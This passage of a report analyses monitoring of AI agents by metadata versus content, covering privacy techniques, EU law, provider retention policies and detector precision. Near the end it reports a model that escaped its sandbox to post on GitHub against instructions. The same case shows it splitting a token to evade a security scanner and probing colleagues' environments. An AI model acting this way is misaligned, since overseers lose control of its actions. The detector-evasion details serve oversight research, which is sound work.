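| Grouping tools into classes | The purpose of a call, such as ordering medicine | Transition probabilities and templates |
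| Rounding times | The exact moment when someone used the agent | Latency checks |
| Padding traffic | Message sizes, from an observer on the network | Traffic classifiers |
| Replacing identifiers | Who started the run | Baselines for individual users |
| Short retention | Old runs, from anyone who gets the log later | Baselines and searches for slow attacks |
| Scoring on the user's machine | The record of the run, from anyone who receives only the score | Comparisons between users |
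| Releasing only group totals | Individual runs | Every detector that flags single runs |

### Less detail about tools, times and sizes

If the personal assistant's log in the previous section had recorded only "search", "calendar" and "transaction", a prescription order would have looked the same as a restaurant booking.

How much a detector misses depends on which tools share a class. In an earlier example, an edit followed a read 50% of the time and an email followed a read 1% of the time, so the email scored 6.6 bits. If both are logged as "write", a write follows a read 51% of the time and scores 0.97 bits, and the detector can't tell the email from an edit. A company can avoid this by putting tools that send data outside the company in a separate class. Larger classes can also help a detector that has few past runs to learn from, because 20 tools form 400 possible pairs and five classes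 form only 25.

Rounding times makes it harder to find a colleague's record from a few remembered moments. In the earlier example, 1,000 employees each started 20 runs a day, and four exact minutes almost certainly identified one of them. If the log gives only the hour, each employee has a 93% chance of having started a run in a given hour and a 75% chance of matching four hours on different days, so about 750 employees would match. But if everyone used the agent once a day, each would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching all four hours, which would usually still be enough to identify one person. De Montjoye and colleagues also found that making phone records coarser reduced their uniqueness only slowly.

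Latency checks are less useful if the log also rounds durations. If every duration is rounded up to a full minute, an approval after one second looks the same as a 46-second review. It is better to round only the start time of the run and record all later times relative to the start.

Padding means adding meaningless bytes to messages. Suppose each of the five tool results in the invoice run crosses the network once, for a total of 5,628 bytes. Padding each result to the next power of two raises the total to 10,528 bytes but still lets an observer see four different sizes. Padding them all to 8,192 bytes hides the sizes completely but raises the total to 40,960 bytes, more than seven times the original. Both methods leave the number and timing of the messages visible. Unlike most of these protections, padding needn't weaken the operator's own monitor, which can log the true sizes before the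 software adds the padding.

### Why a hash may hide nothing

Suppose a log replaces the recipient of an email with the hash "c19e" (an invented value, and much shorter than a real hash). A reader with the staff directory can hash all 5,000 addresses in it and look for a match:

| Guess | Hash | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's address | 7f3a | No |
| Evan's address | c19e | Yes |

Someone reading the metadata can recover a hashed argument without reversing the hash function, by hashing possible values until one matches. This also works on longer arguments if they follow a pattern. A nine-digit customer number has a billion possible values, and a computer that tries 100 million hashes a second can test them all in ten seconds.

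A company can mix a secret key into the hash of each tool call, using a new key for each run and deleting it when the run ends, so that nobody can later test guesses about what the call contained. Two identical calls in the same run still produce the same hash, so a monitor can detect a loop. But it can no longer detect that 50 different runs sent data to the same outside address.

Anthropic advises companies that build on its models to hash any user IDs they send, which it can use to trace violations to a particular user. A plain hash won't hide IDs that are email addresses or consecutive numbers, so a random ID is better, provided the company stores the table linking IDs to people separately. Even then, someone who remembers a few times when a colleague used the agent can work out which ID is theirs. Changing the IDs daily limits this, but then the monitor can't detect whether today's runs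 are unusual for that person.

### Keeping records briefly or leaving them on the machine

Deleting run records after a week protects the older ones from a thief or a curious manager. But if the agent makes 20 runs a day, the company has only 140 records. To set an alarm threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the company has to hold back 99 good runs, which leaves at most 41 for the baseline. It can't set a threshold for a 0.1% rate, because that takes 999 good runs. The company could keep the baseline's counts after deleting the records, but a count of one may still describe a single person's run.

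Short retention also helps a patient attacker. An agent that copies one customer record a day would leave only seven reads in a log kept for one week, and many honest agents leave about as many.

A company can avoid collecting the log if each user's computer scores its own runs and sends back only the score. This protects the details, but the central monitor can no longer detect that 40 users' agents contacted the same server on the same afternoon. The software on the machine also has to be trustworthy, because an agent that controls the computer may be able to alter the log or the score, and an attacker with a copy of the detector can practise against it. An alarm still reveals something about the user to whoever receives it, as in the case of the employee looking for another job.

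Releasing only group totals can still expose individuals. Suppose one report shows that a team's runs called a symptom-search tool seven times this month, and a second report, which leaves out Dana, shows four. Anyone with both reports can work out that Dana's agent made three of the calls.

### Differential privacy for a total

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what such comparisons can reveal. A procedure that releases information from a log is ε-differentially private if, for any two logs that are identical except for one run, the probability of any set of outputs from one log is at most e^ε times its probability from the other. At ε = 0, the output can't depend on the run. At ε = 1, the run can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e, or about 2.718.

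To release a count, such as 400 of 10,000 runs ending in an error, the operator adds random noise to it. Each run adds either 0 or 1 to the count, so changing one run moves the count by at most 1. The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose probability density at x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Moving the count by 1 changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

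The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1. The operator might publish 401.4 errors instead of 400, an error rate of 4.01% instead of 4.00%. The noise exceeds 5 in either direction less than 1% of the time. Noise this small makes almost no difference to an operator who wants to know whether an update caused more errors.

The guarantee covers only a single run. If an employee contributed up to 20 runs, protecting all of them at ε = 1 would take 20 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 28, which is still only 0.28% of 10,000 runs. Privacy loss also adds up across counts. An operator who publishes ten counts about the same runs, each at ε = 1, can guarantee only ε = 10 overall. A lower total would require more noise in each count.

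### Why an alarm can't have the same protection

Now suppose the operator wants to protect a run from the person who receives the alarms. The output is no longer a total but one of two values, "alarm" or "no alarm". Let b be any bad run and g any good one. Replacing g with b changes one run, so differential privacy requires:

P(alarm for b) ≤ e^ε × P(alarm for g)

This holds for every pair of a bad run and a good run. The average of the left side over all bad runs is the monitor's recall. The average of the probability on the right over all good runs is the false positive rate. Therefore:

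recall ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 2.7%. If 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, the operator gets, on average, 99 false alarms and fewer than three true ones.

A better detector wouldn't help, because even a monitor that identified every bad run correctly, without false alarms, would have to leave most of them unflagged to satisfy the guarantee. Allowing more false alarms raises the limit on recall, but the guarantee also applies to the absence of an alarm, which sets a second limit. The two limits meet at a recall of 73% and a false positive rate of 27%. To reach 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate, ε would have to be at least 4.5. An alarm could then be 90 times as likely for a bad run as for a good one, so the guarantee would provide little privacy.

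Strong differential privacy limits how much any one run can affect the output. This suits totals, because one run out of 10,000 barely affects them anyway, but it doesn't suit alarms, which are useful only if they depend heavily on one run.

The bound applies only if the protected run is the one the alarm is about. A company can avoid it by using differential privacy to protect the past runs in its baseline and sending exact alarms about new ones. However, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 hardly affects a transition between tools that occurred 500 times, but makes a transition that never occurred hard to distinguish from one that occurred once. A run with many transitions would need more noise than this. Detectors give their highest scores to rare transitions, so the noise most distorts the counts that most need to be accurate. The company can also avoid the bound by sending the alarm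 only to the user, who already knows what the agent was asked to do.

### When a log is personal data

In the European Union, these protections also affect which rules apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to a person who can be identified directly or indirectly, including through an identification number or online identifier. A log with employees' email addresses is personal data, and it remains so for a company that replaces the addresses with random IDs but keeps the table linking the two.

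The harder case is a vendor that receives the log without the table. Under the GDPR, data is personal if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a website operator's record of visitors' changing internet addresses can be personal data if the operator has a legal way to get help identifying the visitors. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it confirmed that data with replaced identifiers may be personal for the organisation that can reverse the replacement but not for a recipient that can't. A vendor can't assume that random IDs make a log anonymous, because it might still identify people from exact times. A total with enough noise added is much more likely to fall outside the GDPR.

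Some logs may fall under the GDPR's stricter rules for health data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that details of an online order for medicines from a pharmacy are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and are only probably for the customer. The case isn't identical, because the tool names in the earlier log don't identify the medicine, but a company would be unwise to assume that "order_prescription" next to an email address falls outside those rules.

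The Court has also rejected the argument that metadata is less private than content. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies keep records of who communicated with whom, when and where for six months to two years. It found that such records can allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it described them as no less sensitive than the content of communications. Later judgments allow exceptions, for example when a state faces a serious threat to national security. These cases concern laws that force providers to keep everyone's communications data, so they don't directly decide how long a company may keep its own agent logs. But they weaken any defence that rests only on the logs containing no content.

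The GDPR permits monitoring but requires a legal basis and a specific purpose. The company may collect only the data that purpose needs and keep it only as long as necessary. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Freshfields, another law firm, expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

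### Logs that the AI Act requires

EU law also sets a minimum for what some systems must record. The AI Act's rule on record-keeping (*Article 12*, on the European Commission's website) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so an agent that ranks job applicants probably qualifies, while one that fixes invoices probably doesn't.

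Article 19 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use such systems. Deleting these logs after a week or a month would therefore normally break the rules.

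These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates. The requirements for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I start in August 2028.

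Article 12 doesn't settle whether metadata is enough. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those fields include the start and end of each use, the people who verified the result, and the input that led to a match, which is content. For other systems, the log has to be good enough to identify risks. A list of tool names might show that a recruitment agent skipped a required human review, but not that it rejected an applicant because of her age.

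### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep when they retain no prompts

Some business customers don't want an AI provider to keep any of their data. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer them "zero data retention", but the term covers mainly prompts and responses:

| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic's original arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Not kept after processing, with the exceptions below | Not stored after the response, with the exceptions below |
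| Flagged content | Images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review | Inputs and outputs of flagged sessions, for up to two years |
| Safety classifier results | No promise to delete them | Kept to enforce the usage policy |
| Usage data | Account data, usage statistics, billing information | Claude Code usage statistics, if the customer has metrics logging switched on |
| Temporary technical data | Encrypted cache data for up to 24 hours | Hashes and token-count estimates for checking the cache, kept briefly |
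| Agents hosted by the provider | Not covered | Not covered, unless the customer hosts them itself |

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs can contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as classifier results. Zero data retention removes "customer content" from the logs, but OpenAI's wording doesn't rule out keeping the derived metadata. Customers can choose the region where OpenAI stores their content, but that choice doesn't cover metadata or usage data.

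Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the arrangement shown in the table's last column. The company's help page adds that Anthropic still keeps safety classifier results, but doesn't say for how long. A 2024 version of Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* gave a retention period of seven years for such scores and at most two years for flagged prompts. A score can be revealing even after the prompts are deleted, for example if a biological weapons classifier flags a pharmaceutical company's requests.

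Anthropic now requires special permission to use its original arrangement with its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, all versions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and requires at least 30 days' retention by default. OpenAI has no such general requirement, but it reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular customers and models after written notice.

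OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that some misuse becomes visible only across several requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. In its risk report, which Axios also cites, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

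OpenAI and Anthropic have since developed similar compromises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduces Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems analyse related requests while the content stays in customer-controlled storage. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff can review them.

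Software reads the content in both, so neither is a metadata monitor. They limit what people outside the customer's company learn from that content. The arguments for keeping data are plausible, but neither announcement gives figures for how many attacks the companies detected only by checking several requests together. Customers therefore can't tell from the announcements how much the extra retention improves safety.

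### A call in the log doesn't show who authorised it

Keeping a log for six months is of limited use if it leaves out what an investigator needs. The invoice log records that the agent called the email tool and that the call succeeded, but not whether the user had asked for that email, whether company policy allowed it, or whether the agent simply had access to an account that could send it.

Shi and DiFranzo examined how often public descriptions of agents explain such things. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public artifacts, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. This table shows how many clearly described each function:

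| Function | Clearly described, of 63 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 |
| A check before an important action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

The only clear description of a way to challenge an action came from general work on AI design, not from an agent system. Many other artifacts mentioned these functions without enough detail. For example, 40 described a check only partially, often mentioning human review without saying when it took place.

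These counts don't measure how many agents lack such controls. Shi and DiFranzo chose artifacts with plenty of technical detail, a single person did the main coding, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Many of the research papers were about what agents can do, so it isn't surprising that they don't discuss appeals. But the pattern was similar in the 17 other artifacts, where nine clearly described traces and only one clearly described a check before an important action.

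Much of the missing information could be recorded without storing content. For each call, a log could include the ID of the permission that allowed it, the policy version in force, the approver's role and the time of approval. Claude Code's record of users' decisions on tool calls already supplies part of this. These fields would not always show whether the agent stayed within the scope of the approval. If the user approved "send_email" and the agent wrote to Evan instead of Dana, the permission ID would be valid, and only the request and the recipient's address would show that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

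Shi and DiFranzo warn against solving this by keeping everything, because richer logs also let more people watch employees and read private records. They suggest giving each action an ID and creating a separate, limited view for each audience. A developer might get the full sequence of calls. A customer whose invoice the agent changed might get only the action that affected it, the authority claimed for that action, the name of the responsible company and a way to ask for a correction.

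## When does a monitor need to read content?

When a metadata monitor raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether the run was bad, which usually means reading what the agent read and wrote. More alarms mean more reading, and when bad runs are rare, most alarms are false.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor performs as well as Deep Fingerprinting, one of the traffic classifiers that Li and colleagues tested. Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 2 in 189, or about 1.1%. The monitor would catch 85 bad runs but also flag about 1,057 good ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be real.

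In the original test, 17 of the classifier's 19 alarms (89%) were real. The classifier is no worse in the company's case, but bad runs are much rarer. An alarm multiplies the odds that a run is bad by the recall divided by the false positive rate, which is about 80 here. In the test, the odds before an alarm were 20 to 189, and an alarm raised them to about 8.5 to 1. At the company, the odds start at 1 to 999, so an alarm raises them to only about 1 to 12.

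Because the test included just 20 malicious runs, the monitor might catch from 62 to 97 of the company's bad runs, and its precision could be between 5.5% and 8.4%. Uncertainty about the false positive rate affects precision more. Two false alarms in 189 good runs are compatible with a true rate of 0.13% to 3.8%, or between about 130 and 3,770 false alarms at the company. With 85 bad runs caught, precision would be 40% at the lowest of these rates and 2% at the highest. These ranges assume that the company faces the same kinds of misuse as the test included.

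Base rates are less of a problem for ordinary failures, which are usually more common than attacks. If one run in twenty failed instead of one in a hundred, the precision of the detector that Naagarajan and Streif tested would rise from 6% to 25%.

### Reading only the flagged runs

The company can use the metadata monitor to choose which runs to read. Suppose it sends the 1,142 flagged runs to a second detector that works as well as the one Zavrak trained on the text of tool arguments and results. That detector had a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 10.7%, so it would flag about 65 of the 85 bad runs and 113 of the 1,057 good ones:

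| Design | Runs whose content software reads | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0 | 85 | 1,057 | 7% |
| Content detector on every run | 100,000 | 77 | 10,689 | 0.7% |
| Metadata first, then content | 1,142 | 65 | 113 | 37% |

If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking takes about 15 hours with the two-stage design, 95 hours with metadata alone, and almost 900 hours with the content detector on every run. The two-stage design catches 12 fewer bad runs than reading everything, but its software reads the content of only about 1% of runs.

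The figures in the table come from different datasets, so they don't show that metadata is better evidence than content. Li and colleagues' classifier looked for three malicious tasks it had seen in training, while Zavrak's detector looked for falsified tool calls in unfamiliar tasks. On Zavrak's data, metadata did much worse than content.

The result also depends on the second detector. XGBoost, using the same kind of text features, had a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 7.1% in Zavrak's main test, so it would leave 79 bad runs and 75 good ones flagged. On the subtler attacks in ATBench, Zavrak's best detector by AUROC had a recall of 61.3% and a false positive rate of 21.1%, which would leave 52 bad runs and 223 good ones flagged.

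These calculations assume that the two detectors make mistakes independently. But a good run that triggers the first detector may be more likely to trigger the second. An authorised security test, for example, could look like an attack in both its traffic and its text. If the content detector flagged half of the good runs it received, the company would have about 529 false alarms instead of 113, and precision would fall to 11%.

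Even if the two stages' errors aren't independent, the two-stage design would catch between 62 and 77 of the 100 bad runs. The first detector misses 15 and the second would miss 23, so the design catches 62 if they miss different runs and 77 if the 15 are among the 23. The number of false alarms could be anywhere from zero to 1,057. An operator who wants to know the precision of a two-stage monitor therefore has to test both stages together on the same runs.

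### What the first stage misses

The second stage can't catch a bad run that the first stage missed, because it never receives that run. The content detector might have recognised some of those 15 runs.

The loss is much greater for attacks that change only content. In the invoice example, the email to Evan leaves the same metadata as the email to Dana, so the first stage flags it only as often as it flags a good run. The two-stage design would catch fewer than one in 100 of these attacks on average. The company could lower the first-stage threshold, but to flag half of these attacks it would have to read half of all good runs too.

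Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would help the company estimate how many bad runs it is missing. If 15 bad runs were left among the 98,858 unflagged ones, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 14% chance of including at least one. If the first stage had missed nearly all 100 bad runs, the sample would include about one on average. Sampling can therefore reveal a serious blind spot over several months, but it won't stop many attacks.

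Even if software reads the content of only 1% of runs, the company may have to store the content of all of them for a while. Many metadata scores, such as the total number of steps, are final only when the run ends, and the software needs the content if the score is high. The company can limit the risk of storing content by encrypting it and deleting it once the run passes the metadata check. Zavrak's detector also works only on completed runs, so it is suitable for an audit or investigation but too late to stop an agent from sending an email.

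### Using content without showing it to people

Software can read content and give people only a result. Four ways of doing this differ in what they disclose and whom the user has to trust:

| Method | What people learn | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that emits only labels | The type of problem in a particular run or set of requests | Whoever runs the classifier |
| Summaries of groups | What many conversations have in common | The provider, and the model that leaves out private details |
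| Processing in protected hardware | Whatever the software inside sends out | The chip maker and whoever inspects the software |
| Scores from model activations | One number per run | Whoever runs the model |

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses the first method. OpenAI can act against a customer based on an alert, but its staff see only the alert's category and severity. At the precision of the two-stage design above, they would have 178 alarms and no way to tell the 65 real ones from the 113 false ones. OpenAI lets customers investigate alerts in their own records and share content if they want to appeal. This works well for an honest customer, but a customer misusing the model has no reason to share anything.

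Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has a similar weakness because it sends flags to the customer. It can help a company catch a dishonest employee or a hijacked agent, but it does little if the company itself is the attacker and nobody else receives the flag. Anthropic had opened a beta version to business customers by late November 2026, according to a Russian news article, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

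Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses the second method. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst can learn that many people ask for help with visa applications, for example, without reading any of their conversations.

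This is useful for finding kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic used Clio to find a group of accounts producing spam with similar prompts, which would have been hard to notice one conversation at a time. But an operator can't tell which run to stop from a description of a large group. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts, so users also have to trust Anthropic's access controls.

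Urania, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, produces similar summaries with differential privacy, so its privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model recognising private details. The bound in the previous section implies that when this guarantee is strong, a monitor can't reliably identify a single bad run from the summaries.

Protected hardware can reduce how much the user has to trust the provider. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) explains that prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. The computation needs readable data, but only inside the protected part of the processor. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the main processor encrypts data before sending it to the graphics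 processor, which decrypts it only after its secure components have verified the environment.

Before sending any data, the customer's software can request a hash of the program running on the hardware. The hardware returns the hash, signed with a key that the chip maker vouches for. If the hash matches a version that the customer has approved, the customer's software sends the data. The signature proves which program is running, but someone still has to inspect that program to make sure it sends out only a safety label.

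In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for this technology, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. For example, an update to a safety classifier changes its hash, so each customer has to approve the new version or trust somebody else to do so. Protected hardware also doesn't hide the sizes and times of messages on the network, so it doesn't prevent traffic analysis.

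### Scores from inside the model

The fourth method uses the model's internal activations. Naagarajan and Streif recorded these just before each of the agent's actions and compared them with the activations from successful runs. If h₁ to h_d are the activations at one step, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the i-th activation in successful runs, the score of the step is:

z = √[(1/d) × Σ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²]

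If every activation is two standard deviations from its mean, the step scores 2. The run's score is the highest score of any step. For the smaller Llama model, d is 4,096, but the calculation takes about a millisecond per run and doesn't require rerunning the model.

When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of these scores that transcript length could predict, the AUROC for detecting failed runs fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so some of the information was also available from metadata. On arithmetic problems, activations scored higher than text similarity with Qwen2.5-7B (0.733 compared with 0.579) but slightly lower with Mistral-Small-24B (0.63 compared with 0.67).

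The operator also needs a new baseline whenever the agent changes, just as it does when monitoring tool order. Naagarajan and Streif tested only failures, so their results don't show whether activations can reveal an attack. Activations should count as content, since the model computes them from the text and someone might be able to recover part of that text. The privacy benefit comes from discarding the activations and keeping only the score.

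### What OpenAI disclosed about its monitor

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with an internal model that can work on a task for very long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark required posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub.

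In another case, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token, a code that gives access to a system. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the complete token never appeared in the text the scanner checked.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the ones they missed were low severity. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to connect to other employees' computing environments without a good reason,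 which some security teams would consider serious.

OpenAI gives no recall or false positive rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the new runs. OpenAI says the first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious and that it has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The test is evidence that the monitor caught some real problems, but an operator can't use it to estimate the number of false alarms.

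OpenAI also doesn't say which inputs the monitor reads. It probably reads content, because it looks for violations of a user's restrictions and needs those restrictions as input. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) refers to monitors that detect unsafe behaviour from a model's "reasoning and actions", and says that OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, a summary of the company's new safety measures, OpenAI has also added a multistage system that runs at every token the model generates and escalates concerns. The system is part of OpenAI's monitoring of the model's reasoning, so even its first stage probably uses more than metadata.

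Metadata might have been enough to catch the GitHub incident. A rule against outside connections, checked from outside the sandbox, would have raised an alarm when the model reached GitHub. The split token would have been much harder to detect, since ordinary programs also split and join text. But the model said in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was trying to avoid the scanner, so a monitor that read either would have had direct evidence.

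### The case for metadata and the case for content

The best argument for using only metadata is that an attacker can write messages to any monitor that reads text. A web page with hidden instructions for an agent can also include a message to the monitor claiming that the user approved the action. Advani's rewritten closing messages, for example, changed some of the judges' verdicts. Such text can't influence a program that counts forbidden connections, provided the agent can't alter the program's records.

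Stored prompts are also valuable to thieves, and a company may later use them for purposes unrelated to safety. If the company only wants to stop endless loops or prevent contact between certain agents, reading content would add these risks for little benefit.

The best argument for reading content is that some serious harms leave no trace in the metadata, so better metadata detectors won't catch them.

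Some of these harms are privacy violations. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested whether agents collect more personal data than a task needs. In one type of case, an agent that needed two laboratory fields could request just those or the patient's entire record. Either request is a single call to the same tool. The ten agents tested retrieved unnecessary personal data in 7% to 52% of the 1,182 cases, although nobody was attacking them. The researchers designed the cases to offer this opportunity, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

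An unusually large result might mean that the agent requested too much, or that the two fields it requested contain a long laboratory report. To tell the difference, a monitor has to know what the task required and read the arguments or the result. A company that leaves all content unread to protect its patients' privacy may not notice that its agent is collecting their home addresses.

Reading content can also clear innocent people. In the example at the start of this section, 93% of the metadata alarms are false. A company that reads no content must either ignore most of these alarms or act against people who have probably done nothing wrong.

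How strong each argument is depends on the type of harm:

| Harm | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Endless loops, stuck tools, excessive costs | Metadata |
| An action or connection that a rule prohibits completely | Metadata, if the log identifies the action or destination |
| A missing result that another system can check, such as a refund | The outcome of that check |
| An attack that changes the order of actions | Metadata to select runs, then content to confirm the attack |
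| A wrong recipient, a false value, malware, unnecessary collection of personal data | Content from the start |

People who favour monitoring metadata and people who favour reading content should be able to agree on most of the table. They disagree about the last row, where a company that won't read content will miss nearly all of the harm.

Even there, the company can choose what to read by the type of action, instead of reading everything or waiting for a suspicious score. For example, whenever an agent sends an email, software could compare the message and its recipient with the user's request. In the invoice run, these amount to 171 bytes, about 3% of the content of the request, tool calls and final reply. The software could detect that the user had asked for an email to Dana and the agent had written to Evan, without reading the source code or the test report.
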